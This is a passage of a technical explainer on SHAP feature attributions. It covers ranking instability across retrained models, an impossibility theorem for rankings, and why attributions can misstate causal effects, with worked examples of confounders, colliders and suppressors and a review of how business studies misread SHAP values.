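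The test used simulated regression data with 50 features in ten correlated groups of five. Each method ranked the features by importance on each of 50 fresh datasets. Its stability is the average rank correlation between pairs of those rankings, where 1 means identical. The last column gives the typical prediction error, which can't fall below 0.5 because of noise in the data.

| Method | Stability, correlation 0 | Stability, correlation 0.9 | Prediction error, correlation 0.9 |
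|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 30 tuned models | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.613 |
| One model with about 15,000 trees | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.733 |
| Average over 30 random seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.576 |
| Average over varied models (DASH) | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.591 |

Caraker and colleagues' method, DASH, trains 200 models with different settings, keeps a varied selection of the accurate ones and averages their SHAP values. Averaging over models retrained with different seeds worked equally well here, which suggests that the benefit comes from averaging over independently trained models rather than from how DASH selects them.

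The very large model is less convincing evidence. It was the least stable, as the theory predicts, but it also made the worst predictions and was less stable than the others even without correlated features, so overfitting may explain part of the gap in stability. A more direct test measured how much of a group's importance went to its top feature as the number of trees increased. That share kept growing in a single boosted sequence but stayed flat in an average of separate models with the same total number of trees.

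On real data, the benefit of averaging varied widely. Breast Cancer Wisconsin, a classification dataset, has 30 measurements of cell nuclei, with 21 pairs correlated above 0.9. The ranking from a single tuned model had a stability of 0.376, and DASH raised it to 0.925. Picking the best of 200 models instead of 30 didn't help; stability was 0.339. On a superconductor regression dataset, DASH raised stability from 0.840 to 0.964. On California house prices, the increase from 0.969 to 0.978 was not statistically significant.

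Averaging over models also leaves most of the variation from the data. In a smaller experiment, Caraker and colleagues used seven training seeds on each of seven simulated datasets. Compared with a single tuned model, DASH cut the variation in importance between training seeds by 86%, but the variation between datasets by only 31%. An average over many models can therefore look very stable when the data stay the same.

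DASH averages signed values, but these experiments score only rankings by average magnitude. They don't show how often a sign changes.

### An impossibility theorem for rankings

The same three researchers turned the instability of rankings into a theorem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider rankings of features by global importance, such as the average magnitude of their SHAP values, and define three properties:

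- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the greater importance in that model.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model.
- It is *complete* if it decides every pair, with no ties.

A class of models has the *Rashomon property* if, for any two features j and k in the same correlated group, one model in the class gives j more importance than k and another gives k more than j. The theorem is that no feature ranking for such a class can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

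The proof uses two models that order features j and k oppositely by importance. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, say j above k, and a stable ranking keeps that order for both models. But one of the models gives k more importance, so a faithful ranking must put k above j for that model, which is a contradiction. The researchers also checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

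The proof is short because its conclusion follows almost directly from its premise. If two models rank two features in opposite orders, no single ranking can match both. The practical question is when good models disagree like this, and correlation alone doesn't guarantee that they will. The paper shows that reversals are unavoidable if the two features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training algorithm treats them alike. That argument would also cover two uncorrelated features of equal importance, since chance would decide which one ranks first. Correlation makes reversals more likely because importance can shift between correlated features with little loss of accuracy.

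Their examples show that correlated features change order more often when they are also similar in importance. In the breast cancer data, the largest perimeter and largest area of the nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order in only 2%. In a set of 32,581 loans, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order never changed.

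Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets, most of them classification tasks, to find out how common instability is. They trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds on each dataset and looked at pairs of features with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if the less common order of at least one pair appeared in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable.

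A dataset counts as unstable if it has even one unstable pair of features, so datasets with many features have more chances to qualify. Only 12 of the 34 datasets with fewer than 20 features were unstable, compared with 40 of the 43 larger ones. A swap between two features that hardly matter also counts as much as a swap at the top of the ranking. The researchers call the 68% figure conservative because an unstable pair can go undetected with only 20 models, but they estimate the chance of detecting one at about 60% in one passage and 32% in another. Checking many pairs per dataset also makes false alarms more likely. The 68% is best read as the share of datasets with instability anywhere in the ranking.

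In the paper's more detailed tests on regression data, the order was unstable for 1 of 28 feature pairs in the California housing data, 15 of 45 in a dataset on diabetes progression, and 643 of 2,850 in house sales from Ames, Iowa. These counts include uncorrelated pairs.

Neither the theorem nor the survey is about signs, which average magnitudes discard. The models 1.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ and 0.9x₁ + 1.1x₂ rank the two features in opposite orders, but their coefficients have the same signs. The models 3x₁ − x₂ and 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ both rank feature 1 first, but their coefficients for feature 2 have opposite signs. The stability of a ranking is therefore a poor guide to whether the signs would survive retraining.

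The paper extends the theorem to conditional SHAP when two features have equal effects and symmetrical causal roles. That fits the near-tie between 1.02 and 0.98 above. But the paper's supporting experiments use the SHAP package's interventional mode, which computes marginal SHAP, so they don't test how stable conditional values are.

Feature rankings can matter a great deal to individuals. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, trained 25 models, and looked up the top reason for each rejection. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the top reason varied between models.

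### Retraining compared with rerunning SHAP

Two explanations of the same case can differ because the model changed or because SHAP drew different background rows (the sampling error covered in section two). Hwang and colleagues use the term *explanation multiplicity* when one case has several valid but different explanations. To compare the two causes, they varied the training seed with the SHAP settings fixed, then varied the background rows with the model fixed.

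Retraining generally caused more disagreement than drawing new background rows on the two small datasets (392 and 988 rows), but it caused less on the two large ones (about 45,000 rows each). All the tasks were classification, but the same pattern is plausible for regression, since coefficients vary less from sample to sample when there is more data. Which source causes more disagreement also depends on the number of background rows, which was 100 here.

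*The Attribution Impossibility* reports a test on the breast cancer data, which has 569 rows. Rerunning SHAP on one neural network with new background rows made 11% of feature pairs unstable, while retraining the network made 87% unstable. An analyst with a small dataset who reruns SHAP several times and gets the same answer has therefore checked only the smaller source of variation.

Fixing the random seed makes the result reproducible, but the order of similar features may still depend on which rows are in the data. Caraker and colleagues found that the boosting program XGBoost produces identical rankings for every seed if each tree uses all the rows and all the features. When they instead gave each model a different 80% of the rows, 45 feature pairs became unstable.

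### What the remedies give up

**Averaging** the attributions over many models reduces the effect of any one training run. But for f and g, the average marginal value of feature 2 is zero for every house, although f adds the feature and g subtracts it. SHAP values are linear in the model, so the averages are the exact SHAP values of the averaged model, which here is 2x₁. They therefore explain prices set with the averaged model, but not prices set with f or g alone. *The Attribution Impossibility* averages magnitudes instead, which would give feature 2 an importance of 1 but lose the sign.

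Averaging attributions across models can also hide the fact that an accurate model ranks the features differently. Laberge and colleagues trained five neural networks on simulated data in which two features had interchangeable roles. Four networks ranked feature 2 above feature 1, and so did the average, with values of 4.65 and 3.90. The fifth ranked feature 1 higher and had the second-lowest test error of the five. Reporting the range next to the average would have shown that the order was in doubt.

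The closer two features are in importance, the more models are needed to rank them reliably. Caraker and colleagues calculate that getting the order right 95% of the time requires averaging over about 2.71 × σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the average difference in importance and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, this comes to about 120. With averages of 25 models, the order still changed in 30% of comparisons. They report no changes with 50, but they had trained only 50 models in total, so that result does not show that a new set of 50 would agree. If two features are equally important, no number of models is enough to rank them. Their averages will rarely be exactly equal, so the analyst needs a statistical test to decide when to call a tie.

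**Regularisation** changes the training instead of the explanation. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the error, and that sum is 2 for f but 10 for g. With λ = 0.1 and plenty of data, the best coefficients are about 0.95 each. Among models within the same tolerance of 0.08, now measured in the penalised error, feature 2's attribution at x₂ = 1 ranges from 0.33 to 1.57, so it stays positive.

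That stability comes from the penalty, however. If prices really followed 2x₁, ridge regression with the same λ would produce coefficients of 1.04 and 0.86, so feature 2 would get a stable positive value even though it isn't in the true formula. The penalty also shrinks the predictions, from 2 to 1.90 for the house at (1, 1).

The Lasso penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is 4 for g but 2 for x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 2x₂. The penalty therefore discourages the negative coefficient but does not determine how the credit is divided between the two features. As in the gene study in section four, the Lasso often keeps just one of several correlated features, and Caraker and colleagues note that retraining can change which one. Adding the penalty may make the signs more stable but the ranking less stable.

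**Abstaining** means giving a sign or ranking only if all the good models agree on it. This produces the fewest unsupported statements, but it may leave users without an answer about the feature they care about, as with the missing garage. The result depends on the tolerance and on the kind of model. A sign shared by all good additive models might not be shared by a good neural network. Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting the share of possible statements that survive at each tolerance and choosing a tolerance where a slight increase would remove few more. They also prove that if a ranking of two features survives, averaging over models in the set gives the same ranking, so the two remedies do not contradict each other.

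In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, using single models, the order of correlated features changed in 18.7% of comparisons. Averaging 25 models reduced this to 3.7% and still ranked all 40 pairs. Leaving features unranked when their confidence intervals overlapped reduced it to 3.1%, but ranked only about 22 of the pairs.

The three remedies can be combined with the original explanation. Someone who has to explain a decision already made needs the values from the model that made it, and can report next to them how much those values change when the model is retrained. A ranking can also be reported with a range. *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers* (Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2026) used 20 features to predict physical impairment in 1,961 people in Mexico. The features included weight, height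 and body mass index, which is calculated from the other two. Body mass index ranked 12th by SHAP importance, with a 95% interval from 8th to 20th. Because that interval runs from the top half to last place, the rank alone doesn't establish that body mass index matters less than the 11 features above it.

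## Can a value be read as a causal effect?

An attribution can be exact, faithful to the model and stable under retraining, and still have the wrong sign as an estimate of a feature's causal effect. SHAP only changes the numbers in a model's input, whereas a causal effect is the change in the real outcome when someone changes the feature in the world.

Suppose doctors give higher doses of a drug to sicker patients. Measure every variable as a difference from its average, and let a higher outcome score mean worse health:

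dose = severity + noise

outcome = 2 × severity − 0.5 × dose

Severity and noise are independent, and both have a variance of 1. Each extra unit of the drug lowers the outcome score by 0.5, so the drug helps.

With enough data, a model trained on dose alone learns a slope of +0.5. Half of the variance in dose comes from severity, so patients on a dose of d have an average severity of d/2 and an average outcome of 2 × d/2 − 0.5 × d = +0.5 × d. A patient whose dose is 2 units above average gets an attribution of +1, although the 2 extra units lowered that patient's score by 1. The sign is wrong for every patient whose dose differs from the average. Marginal and conditional SHAP give the same values because there is only one feature, and retraining on more data only brings the slope closer to +0.5.

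Patients on high doses do have worse outcomes on average, so the model isn't faulty. A hospital could use this association to predict how many beds it will need, but a doctor could not use it to choose a dose.

### Changing an input and changing a dose

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this distinction. E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among cases that happen to have X = x. E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y if someone sets X to x, overriding whatever normally determines it. Setting X this way affects the variables that X causes but leaves the causes of X as they were.

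Janzing's group, whose case for marginal SHAP came up in section four, apply this notation to the computer program. Janzing and colleagues draw arrows from the real features to the inputs, and from the inputs to the program's output. Typing in a new value cuts the arrow from one real feature to its input and leaves the other inputs alone. It follows that

E[ output | do(inputs in S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

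The right-hand side is the value function of marginal SHAP, so marginal SHAP describes the causes of the program's output. The equation needs no assumptions about how the real features affect one another, because the program's inputs don't affect one another. Janzing and colleagues say that the output is not a property of the outside world, and that the quantity being predicted may even be a cause of the features.

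For the model trained on dose alone, the two kinds of intervention give opposite results:

E[ prediction | do(dose typed in = d) ] = +0.5 × d

E[ outcome | do(dose given = d) ] = −0.5 × d

This is why "interventional", the other common name for marginal SHAP, misleads people. The intervention changes one cell of a data table, but the name suggests a change in how patients are treated. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) calls its own method "causal" because other researchers already used "interventional" for values that ignore causal relations among the real features.

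### Mediators, colliders and suppressors

In the drug example, severity is a confounder, a common cause of the feature and the outcome:

dose ← severity → outcome, and dose → outcome

Adding severity to the model fixes the problem, since the model then learns 2 × severity − 0.5 × dose. But adding features can also create problems. One kind involves a mediator, which passes on the effect of another feature:

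season → temperature → bike rentals

A model that has both season and temperature may use only temperature. Marginal SHAP then gives temperature all the credit and season none, even though summer brings more rentals than winter. Heskes and colleagues note that a genetic marker could disappear from an explanation in the same way. The zero correctly shows that season doesn't matter if the temperature stays the same, but it isn't the total effect of season. The two effects can also differ when neither is zero. In the model with both severity and dose, severity has a coefficient of +2 but a total effect of +1.5, because sicker patients also get more of the drug.

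A collider is a variable with two causes. Blood glucose is one in this diagram:

body mass index → disease → glucose ← body mass index

Let disease = 0.5 × BMI + noise and glucose = disease + BMI + noise, with both noise terms having a variance of 1. The best prediction of disease from the two features is then

0.5 × glucose − 0.25 × BMI

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, found that a feature's Shapley values can have the opposite sign to its causal effect. They used simulated data on type 2 diabetes, with BMI, current glucose and average blood sugar as features. A higher BMI makes the disease worse, and BMI on its own was positively related to diabetes. Yet its coefficient was negative, and so were its Shapley values for people with a high BMI. The sign reverses because, if two people have the same glucose, BMI accounts for more of the heavier person's reading, which leaves less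 for disease to account for.

A suppressor improves predictions by cancelling noise in another feature:

signal → x₁ ← disturbance → x₂

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the simplest case, with x₁ = signal + disturbance and x₂ = disturbance. The signal equals x₁ − x₂, so x₂ gets a weight of −1 even though it is unrelated to the signal. If the signal is 0 and the disturbance is 1, marginal SHAP gives x₁ a value of +1 and x₂ a value of −1. If the signal and disturbance are normally distributed with equal variances, conditional SHAP gives +0.25 and −0.25, which are smaller but just as misleading. The model does need x₂, because x₁ alone could account for only half of the variance in the signal.

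Martin and Haufe have a medical version, in which a patient eats breakfast before a glucose test for diabetes. In their simulation, each gram of carbohydrate adds 0.4 to the reading and diabetes adds 40. The best classifier subtracts the effect of breakfast, and its log-odds of diabetes are roughly

0.4 × (glucose − 0.4 × carbohydrate − 109)

Each gram of carbohydrate therefore lowers the model's predicted log-odds by 0.16. Breakfast size and diabetes are independent in the simulation, but a reader could easily conclude from this result that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

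Haufe and co-authors pointed out in 2014 that the weights of linear models can highlight suppressors. Wilming, Haufe and others showed in 2023 that many popular explanation methods do too. Their analysis included a Shapley method that correctly gave the suppressor zero, but Martin and Haufe say this holds only for that example and that way of approximating the values. Martin and Haufe also regard suppression and collider bias as the same phenomenon, because x₁ depends on both signal and disturbance. The examples differ in practice because BMI has a real effect whose sign gets reversed, while breakfast has no effect.

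A reader cannot use SHAP values alone to distinguish these cases from those in which a feature really lowers the outcome. Martin and Haufe could tell that the value for breakfast was misleading only because they knew how a glucose test works.

### Asymmetric Shapley values

Several methods build causal knowledge into the calculation. They give different results even for the model that includes severity, f = 2 × severity − 0.5 × dose, with normally distributed data. The table is for a patient with severity 1 and dose 2, whose prediction is 1 above average.

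| Method | Severity | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | +2 | −1 |
| Conditional SHAP | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | +1.5 | −0.5 |
| Causal Shapley values | +1.75 | −0.75 |

Conditional SHAP gives dose the wrong sign even though the model now contains the confounder. Its value for dose is 0.25 × severity for every patient, whatever the dose, so it measures only how sick the patient is.

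*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps the conditional value function but changes the weights on the orders. In the main version, an order counts only if every known cause comes before its effects, and all such orders get equal weight. This breaks the symmetry axiom but keeps the others. Here severity has to come first, so it gets +1.5, its total effect. The dose then gets −0.5 × (2 − 1), because the calculation compares it with the typical dose for someone that sick.

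Asymmetric Shapley values don't require a complete causal graph. Knowing that one feature comes before another is enough to rule out some orders. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to precede the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small value under ordinary conditional SHAP but the largest asymmetric value, at roughly 3% of the model's accuracy, because it predicts several of the later features. This experiment measured feature importance in a classifier, so it doesn't test whether the signs are right.

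The declared order of the features can also affect their values too much. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is true. For a prediction of 1, each feature gets ¼. Declaring that feature 1 comes first changes its value to 0 and feature 2's to ½, even if feature 1 has no effect on feature 2.

### Causal Shapley values

Heskes and colleagues change the value function instead:

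v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

To compute a causal Shapley value, a program sets the known features and draws each missing one from its distribution given its causes. Setting a patient's severity also changes the expected dose, and the expected prediction rises by 1.5. Setting the dose leaves severity at its average, and the expected prediction falls by 1. Setting both raises it by 1. The dose therefore adds −1 if it is set first and −0.5 if it is set second, so its causal Shapley value is the average, −0.75. The same calculation can split each feature's value into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through other features.

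The analyst has to put the features, or groups of features, in causal order. For each group whose members are correlated, the analyst also has to say whether the correlation comes from a hidden common cause or from the features influencing one another. These choices matter because different causal structures can produce identical data. In the next table, two normally distributed features each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.8, and the model returns feature 2. In the case being explained, feature 1 is −1 and feature 2 is 0. Each cell lists the attribution for feature 1, then the attribution for feature 2.

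| Structure | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 causes 2 | 0, 0 | −0.4, +0.4 | −0.8, +0.8 | −0.4, +0.4 |
| 2 causes 1 | 0, 0 | −0.4, +0.4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Hidden cause of both | 0, 0 | −0.4, +0.4 | −0.4, +0.4 | 0, 0 |

The first row could describe a winter day whose temperature equals the yearly average. The causal methods attribute the average prediction to a cold season and a day that was warm for the season. In the last row, changing feature 1 would not affect feature 2, so any credit given to feature 1 reflects a correlation rather than an effect. Causal Shapley values correctly give it no credit, but asymmetric values do give it some. Rozenfeld adds that, with two features, conditional SHAP is exactly the average of the asymmetric values for "1 causes 2" and "2 causes 1", two claims that can't both be true.

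Heskes and colleagues tested causal Shapley values on a boosted-tree model of bike rentals in Washington, DC. They compared a day in October and a day in December 2012, both at about 13 °C, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal SHAP gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based on temperature. Asymmetric Shapley values gave most of the credit to season, and causal Shapley values divided it between season and temperature. The causal explanation is sensible, but there was no known right answer to compare it with, and the researchers say user studies are still needed.

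Even with a perfect graph, causal Shapley values explain the model's prediction, not the outcome. For the model trained on dose alone, setting the dose to 2 gives a prediction of +1, so the causal Shapley value is +1, the same wrong sign as before. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives another example, in which X causes M and M causes Y. A model predicts M from X and Y. When all three equal 1, the prediction is 0.5 above its baseline, and the causal Shapley values are 0.375 for X and 0.125 for Y. Y has a nonzero value because the model uses it, even though changing Y would not change M.

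### Credit for arrows instead of features

Shapley Flow gives credit to the arrows of a causal graph. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, compare the explained case with a reference case and treat each arrow as a channel that carries a feature's new value to whatever it affects. The algorithm opens the channels in many different sequences, credits each change in the prediction to all the arrows on the path that produced it, and averages. For the patient above, compared with an average patient, the result is

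- severity → prediction: +2
- severity → dose: −0.5
- other influences on dose → dose: −0.5
- dose → prediction: −1

The credit flowing into dose equals the credit flowing out. The total is 1 whether the graph is cut just before the prediction (2 − 1) or at the original sources (2 − 0.5 − 0.5). A reader can therefore see the direct and indirect effects of severity separately, instead of as one combined number.

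Shapley Flow requires the analyst to supply the complete causal graph. In tests on linear models, it reproduced all direct and indirect effects without error, whereas marginal SHAP got only the direct effects right. The researchers computed the correct answers from the same graphs, so the tests check only the arithmetic. They drew the graph for their health data themselves and call it an oversimplification.

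Those data also produced an example of a reversed sign. In a model of mortality risk, a 40-year-old compared with a reference aged 35 got +0.10 for age under marginal SHAP and −0.26 under conditional SHAP. The model's predicted risk rises with age, but this person had low serum magnesium, which is typical of someone older than 40. Once magnesium was known, learning the person's actual age lowered the predicted risk, so conditional SHAP made age look protective.

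Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, also assign credit to arrows, but their method, DAG-SHAP, then adds up the credit on each feature's outgoing arrows to get that feature's value. These values sum to the prediction minus the baseline. Sun and colleagues object that asymmetric values give a cause no credit for its interactions with its own effects, because the cause is always added first. They also object that Shapley Flow ignores the part of a mid-chain feature that its causes don't determine, though Wang and colleagues dealt with that by giving every feature a separate noise source.

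Sun and colleagues' worked example has a mistake that changes its conclusion. X₁ and a noise term are uniform between 0 and 1, X₂ is their sum, and the target is the larger of X₁ and X₂, which is always X₂. For X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, they report 1.5 for X₁ and 0.5 for X₂, and conclude that X₁ should get the larger share. But they use a baseline of 0 instead of the target's average, which is 1. With the correct baseline, DAG-SHAP gives 0.5 to each, which is sensible because X₁ and the noise are both 0.5 above average. Causal Shapley values would be 0.25 for X₁ and 0.75 for X₂, so the two methods still differ.

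### From the prediction to the real outcome

Only a method that looks past the model can correct the sign for the model trained on dose alone. do-Shapley, which Jung and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces the prediction with the outcome Y:

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

For a dose of 2, this gives the true effect, −1. The values sum to the expected outcome with all the features set, minus the average outcome. This total may differ from what any particular model predicts.

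Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, list what the method needs. The analyst must know the causal graph, every combination of values must have some chance of occurring, and each effect must be identifiable, meaning that the graph and ordinary observational data are enough to calculate it. If the hospital has recorded severity, the effect of dose is identifiable through the adjustment formula:

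E[ outcome | do(dose = d) ] = average over all patients' severities of E[ outcome | dose = d, severity ]

If nobody recorded severity, the formula can't be used, and in this graph no other formula can replace it. Hidden confounders elsewhere in a graph are acceptable as long as the effects stay identifiable.

Until recently, do-Shapley could require a different formula, and different fitted models, for each of the 2ⁿ sets of features. Parafita and colleagues instead train one model of the whole causal process and use it to simulate every intervention. Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, reduced the computation further. If one feature in a set blocks every path from another feature to the outcome, also setting the blocked feature doesn't change the value, so many sets share the same value. The number of distinct values ranges from n to 2ⁿ, depending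 on the graph. The paper also proves that if the n single-feature effects are identifiable, the effects of all the sets are too. On graphs learned from real data, its estimates were far more accurate than earlier ones. These methods all compute values for a given graph, so a wrong graph would still give wrong values.

*Causal SHAP* and cc-Shapley are newer. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses an existing search procedure, the PC algorithm, to find the graph from the data, and discounts attributions by the estimated strength of the causal links. The analyst doesn't have to draw a graph, but in the two-feature table above, the same data fit all three structures, so no algorithm can choose among them without further assumptions. Some algorithms make such assumptions, for example that relationships are linear and the noise is not normally distributed.

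Martin and Haufe's cc-Shapley is for features that may be effects of the outcome, such as a glucose reading. do-Shapley gives both glucose and breakfast zero in their example, since neither causes diabetes, and causal Shapley values still give breakfast a negative relation to it. cc-Shapley observes the feature of interest and sets the others by intervention:

E[ Y | Xⱼ, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

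The method averages this difference over sets S with the usual Shapley weights. Setting glucose, unlike observing it, creates no link between breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets a value of zero and glucose keeps its positive value. In 3,000 random linear systems, with a graph estimated from the data, the method removed the distortion when a second feature acted mainly as a collider.

However, cc-Shapley values are not causal effects. For the patient with severity 1 and dose 2, the method gives severity +1.75 and dose +0.25. These sum to 2 instead of 1, and dose has the wrong causal sign. The method removes collider bias but not confounding, because part of its average comes from the plain association between dose and outcome. Martin and Haufe acknowledge that the values are not additive and present the method as a measure of relevance to the outcome.

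### When an attribution has a causal sign

In a randomised trial, where chance determines each dose, a model trained on dose alone learns a slope of −0.5 even without data on severity. Marginal SHAP then gives −0.5 × dose, which has the right sign and size.

Without randomisation, a marginal SHAP value can still have a causal sign for one chosen feature. The requirements for the dose are as follows:

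1. The model includes the confounders, or other features that block their influence.
2. It includes no effects of the outcome and, if the question is about the total effect, no mediators.
3. Equally sick patients received different doses, so that the data show what dose does at a given severity.
4. The model has learned the relationship accurately.

Under these conditions, the marginal value function for the dose alone is the same calculation as the adjustment formula above. Both fix the dose and average over severity as it is distributed in the population. The intervention on the model's input in Janzing's argument therefore gives the same number as an intervention on the dose in the world. If dose and severity don't interact in the model, the dose's SHAP value is that number minus the baseline. If they do interact, the SHAP value also includes a share of the joint effect, and its sign could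 differ from the sign of that difference.

The sign is still relative to the background, as in section three. For a drug that helps, a patient whose dose is 1 unit below average gets +0.5, which is the correct causal effect relative to the average dose.

An imperfect measure of a confounder may not be enough. Suppose the hospital records severity with an error whose variance is 1. With normally distributed data, the model then learns

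outcome = 0.67 × recorded severity + 0.17 × dose

so the dose still has the wrong sign. The coefficient becomes negative only when the variance of the error is below 0.5. A table of features that contains a column called "severity" therefore doesn't settle the matter.

A single model also rarely meets the conditions for a causal reading of all its features. If a model includes both severity and dose, the values for dose reflect its total effect, but the values for severity reflect only its direct effect, because severity also affects the outcome through dose. A summary plot shows these two different kinds of effect in the same chart and units, which encourages people to compare them.

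### Estimating one effect instead

An analyst who wants the effect of the dose can estimate it without computing attributions. Double machine learning is one common method. It uses flexible models to remove the influence of the confounders, in these steps:

1. Train a model to predict the outcome from severity. Here it learns 1.5 × severity.
2. Train another to predict the dose from severity. It learns 1 × severity.
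3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value. What remains of the outcome is −0.5 × noise, and what remains of the dose is the noise itself.
4. Regress the remaining outcome on the remaining dose. The slope is −0.5.

Each patient's predictions come from models trained on other patients, which keeps overfitting from biasing the result. The output is an estimated effect with a confidence interval. The analyst needs to know which variables are confounders, but not how every feature affects every other.

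Using two models also protects against small errors in either. Machine-learning methods often shrink coefficients. If a joint model shrinks the coefficient of severity by 10%, from 2 to 1.8, and then fits the dose coefficient as well as it can, the slope for dose becomes −0.4. If the coefficients in both models of the procedure above are 10% too small, the slope is −0.48, because the bias depends mainly on the product of the two errors.

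An effect estimate doesn't replace an attribution when the question is about one prediction. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a model of heart-attack risk. On average, each extra unit of BMI raises the risk by 1 percentage point, and each lost hour of sleep raises it by 2. For someone with 5 more units of BMI and 2 fewer hours of sleep than a reference person, these averages add up to 9 points. The model may predict a rise of 11 because the two features interact for this person. An attribution divides the 11 between the features, for instance into 6.5 for BMI and 4.5 for sleep, which the average effects can't do. But the 6.5 is a share of a prediction, not an estimate of how much losing 5 units of BMI would lower this person's risk.

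Double machine learning cannot detect a missing confounder. If severity is not in the data, the method cannot adjust for it and estimates the effect of the dose as +0.5. As the data grow, the confidence interval narrows around this wrong estimate.

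## What goes wrong when researchers read the data through the values?

A SHAP value describes a model's prediction, but many researchers report it as a finding about the real outcome. Dropping the word "predicted" from "longer contracts lower the predicted risk of cancellation" is enough to turn a statement about the model into a claim about customers.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviews business studies that used SHAP or LIME to explain a machine-learning model. In the paper's first version, 63 of 150 studies (42%) drew conclusions about the data from the explanations. In a revised version, which covers 181 studies up to January 2026, the share is 42.5%.

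The problem is much less common in leading journals. They published 56 of the 181 studies, and 16% of those 56 made such claims, which implies about 54% for the other 125. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of journals. It isn't an estimate for business research as a whole, because the team stopped its general search after finding 150 suitable papers and then added more from the leading journals.

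Human coders and a language model both labelled the studies, and the researchers re-examined the cases where the labels differed. A study could count without causal wording, for example if it used SHAP or LIME to claim that a feature "is associated with" a higher outcome. But it also had to draw managerial insights or recommendations directly from the explanations, without cautioning that they applied only to the model. The criteria seem strict, but they are hard to reproduce exactly because they require a severity score of 4, while the instructions to the language model define a scale from 1 to 3.

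About three quarters of the studies interpreted the direction of a feature's influence, and nearly all interpreted its strength. One typical claim in the review is that features with positive average SHAP values are worth choosing because they have positive effects on the outcome. This is wrong even as a description of the model, because signed SHAP values average to about zero over the background data. The sign of the average therefore depends mostly on which cases the analyst happened to explain.

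### Why raw signs match the truth half the time

Wang and colleagues also tested the explanations on simulated data, where they knew the true effects. The first version of the paper used a simulated loan dataset and 100 synthetic datasets with independent features and yes-or-no outcomes. They measured how often the explanations matched the true direction of each feature's effect, the true ranking of the features, and the true set of most important features. The signs of the raw SHAP values matched the true direction no more often than chance.

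Even a perfect model would have failed this test, so more data would not have helped. As section three showed, an attribution in a linear model has the same sign as the coefficient only when the feature is above its average. If the feature is symmetric around its average, that is half the cases. With a skewed feature, the score could be well below half. For example, a few mansions might pull up the average floor area so far that only 30% of houses exceed it. Only those houses would get a positive value for area, even if every extra square metre raises both the predicted and the actual price.

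The poor scores don't depend on the outcomes being yes-or-no, so a regression model would score just as badly. The result is good evidence against reading a positive value as "more of this raises the outcome", but not evidence that the models had learned the wrong directions.

### Dividing by the distance from the mean

The first version also proposed a correction, which divides each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean:

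φᵢ / (xᵢ − μᵢ)

For a linear model, the correction returns the coefficient exactly, as in section three. In the simulations, it improved the match with the true directions, as one would expect.

Reading the data through the values is less reliable for curved relationships. In the example from section three, the model adds area²/100 thousand euros for a house's area, and the two background houses have 60 and 140 square metres, an average of 100.

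| Area (m²) | SHAP value | Corrected value | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −52.0 | +2.6 | +1.6 |
| 104 | −7.8 | −2.0 | +2.1 |
| 120 | +28.0 | +1.4 | +2.4 |
| 140 | +80.0 | +2.0 | +2.8 |

The prediction rises with area everywhere, but the corrected value is negative for houses between 100 and about 108 square metres, because the SHAP value crosses zero at about 108 square metres instead of at the average of 100. Close to the average, the division also magnifies small errors. At 101 square metres, an error of 1 thousand euros in the SHAP value changes the corrected value by 1 thousand euros per square metre. Plotting the SHAP values of many houses against area and looking at the trend avoids the division.

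Even a perfect correction only recovers the model's slope, and the model may be wrong about the data. In the first version of the paper, errors remained after the correction when features were correlated, and also in a model with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so that model ranked cases almost perfectly. The two measures of floor area in section seven show how this can happen. The models x₁ + x₂ and 3x₁ − x₂ make almost the same predictions, but the correction gives feature 2 a slope of +1 in the first and −1 in the second. Accurate predictions therefore show that the model has the combination of the two features about right, but not that each coefficient is right.

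### What the revised experiments measure

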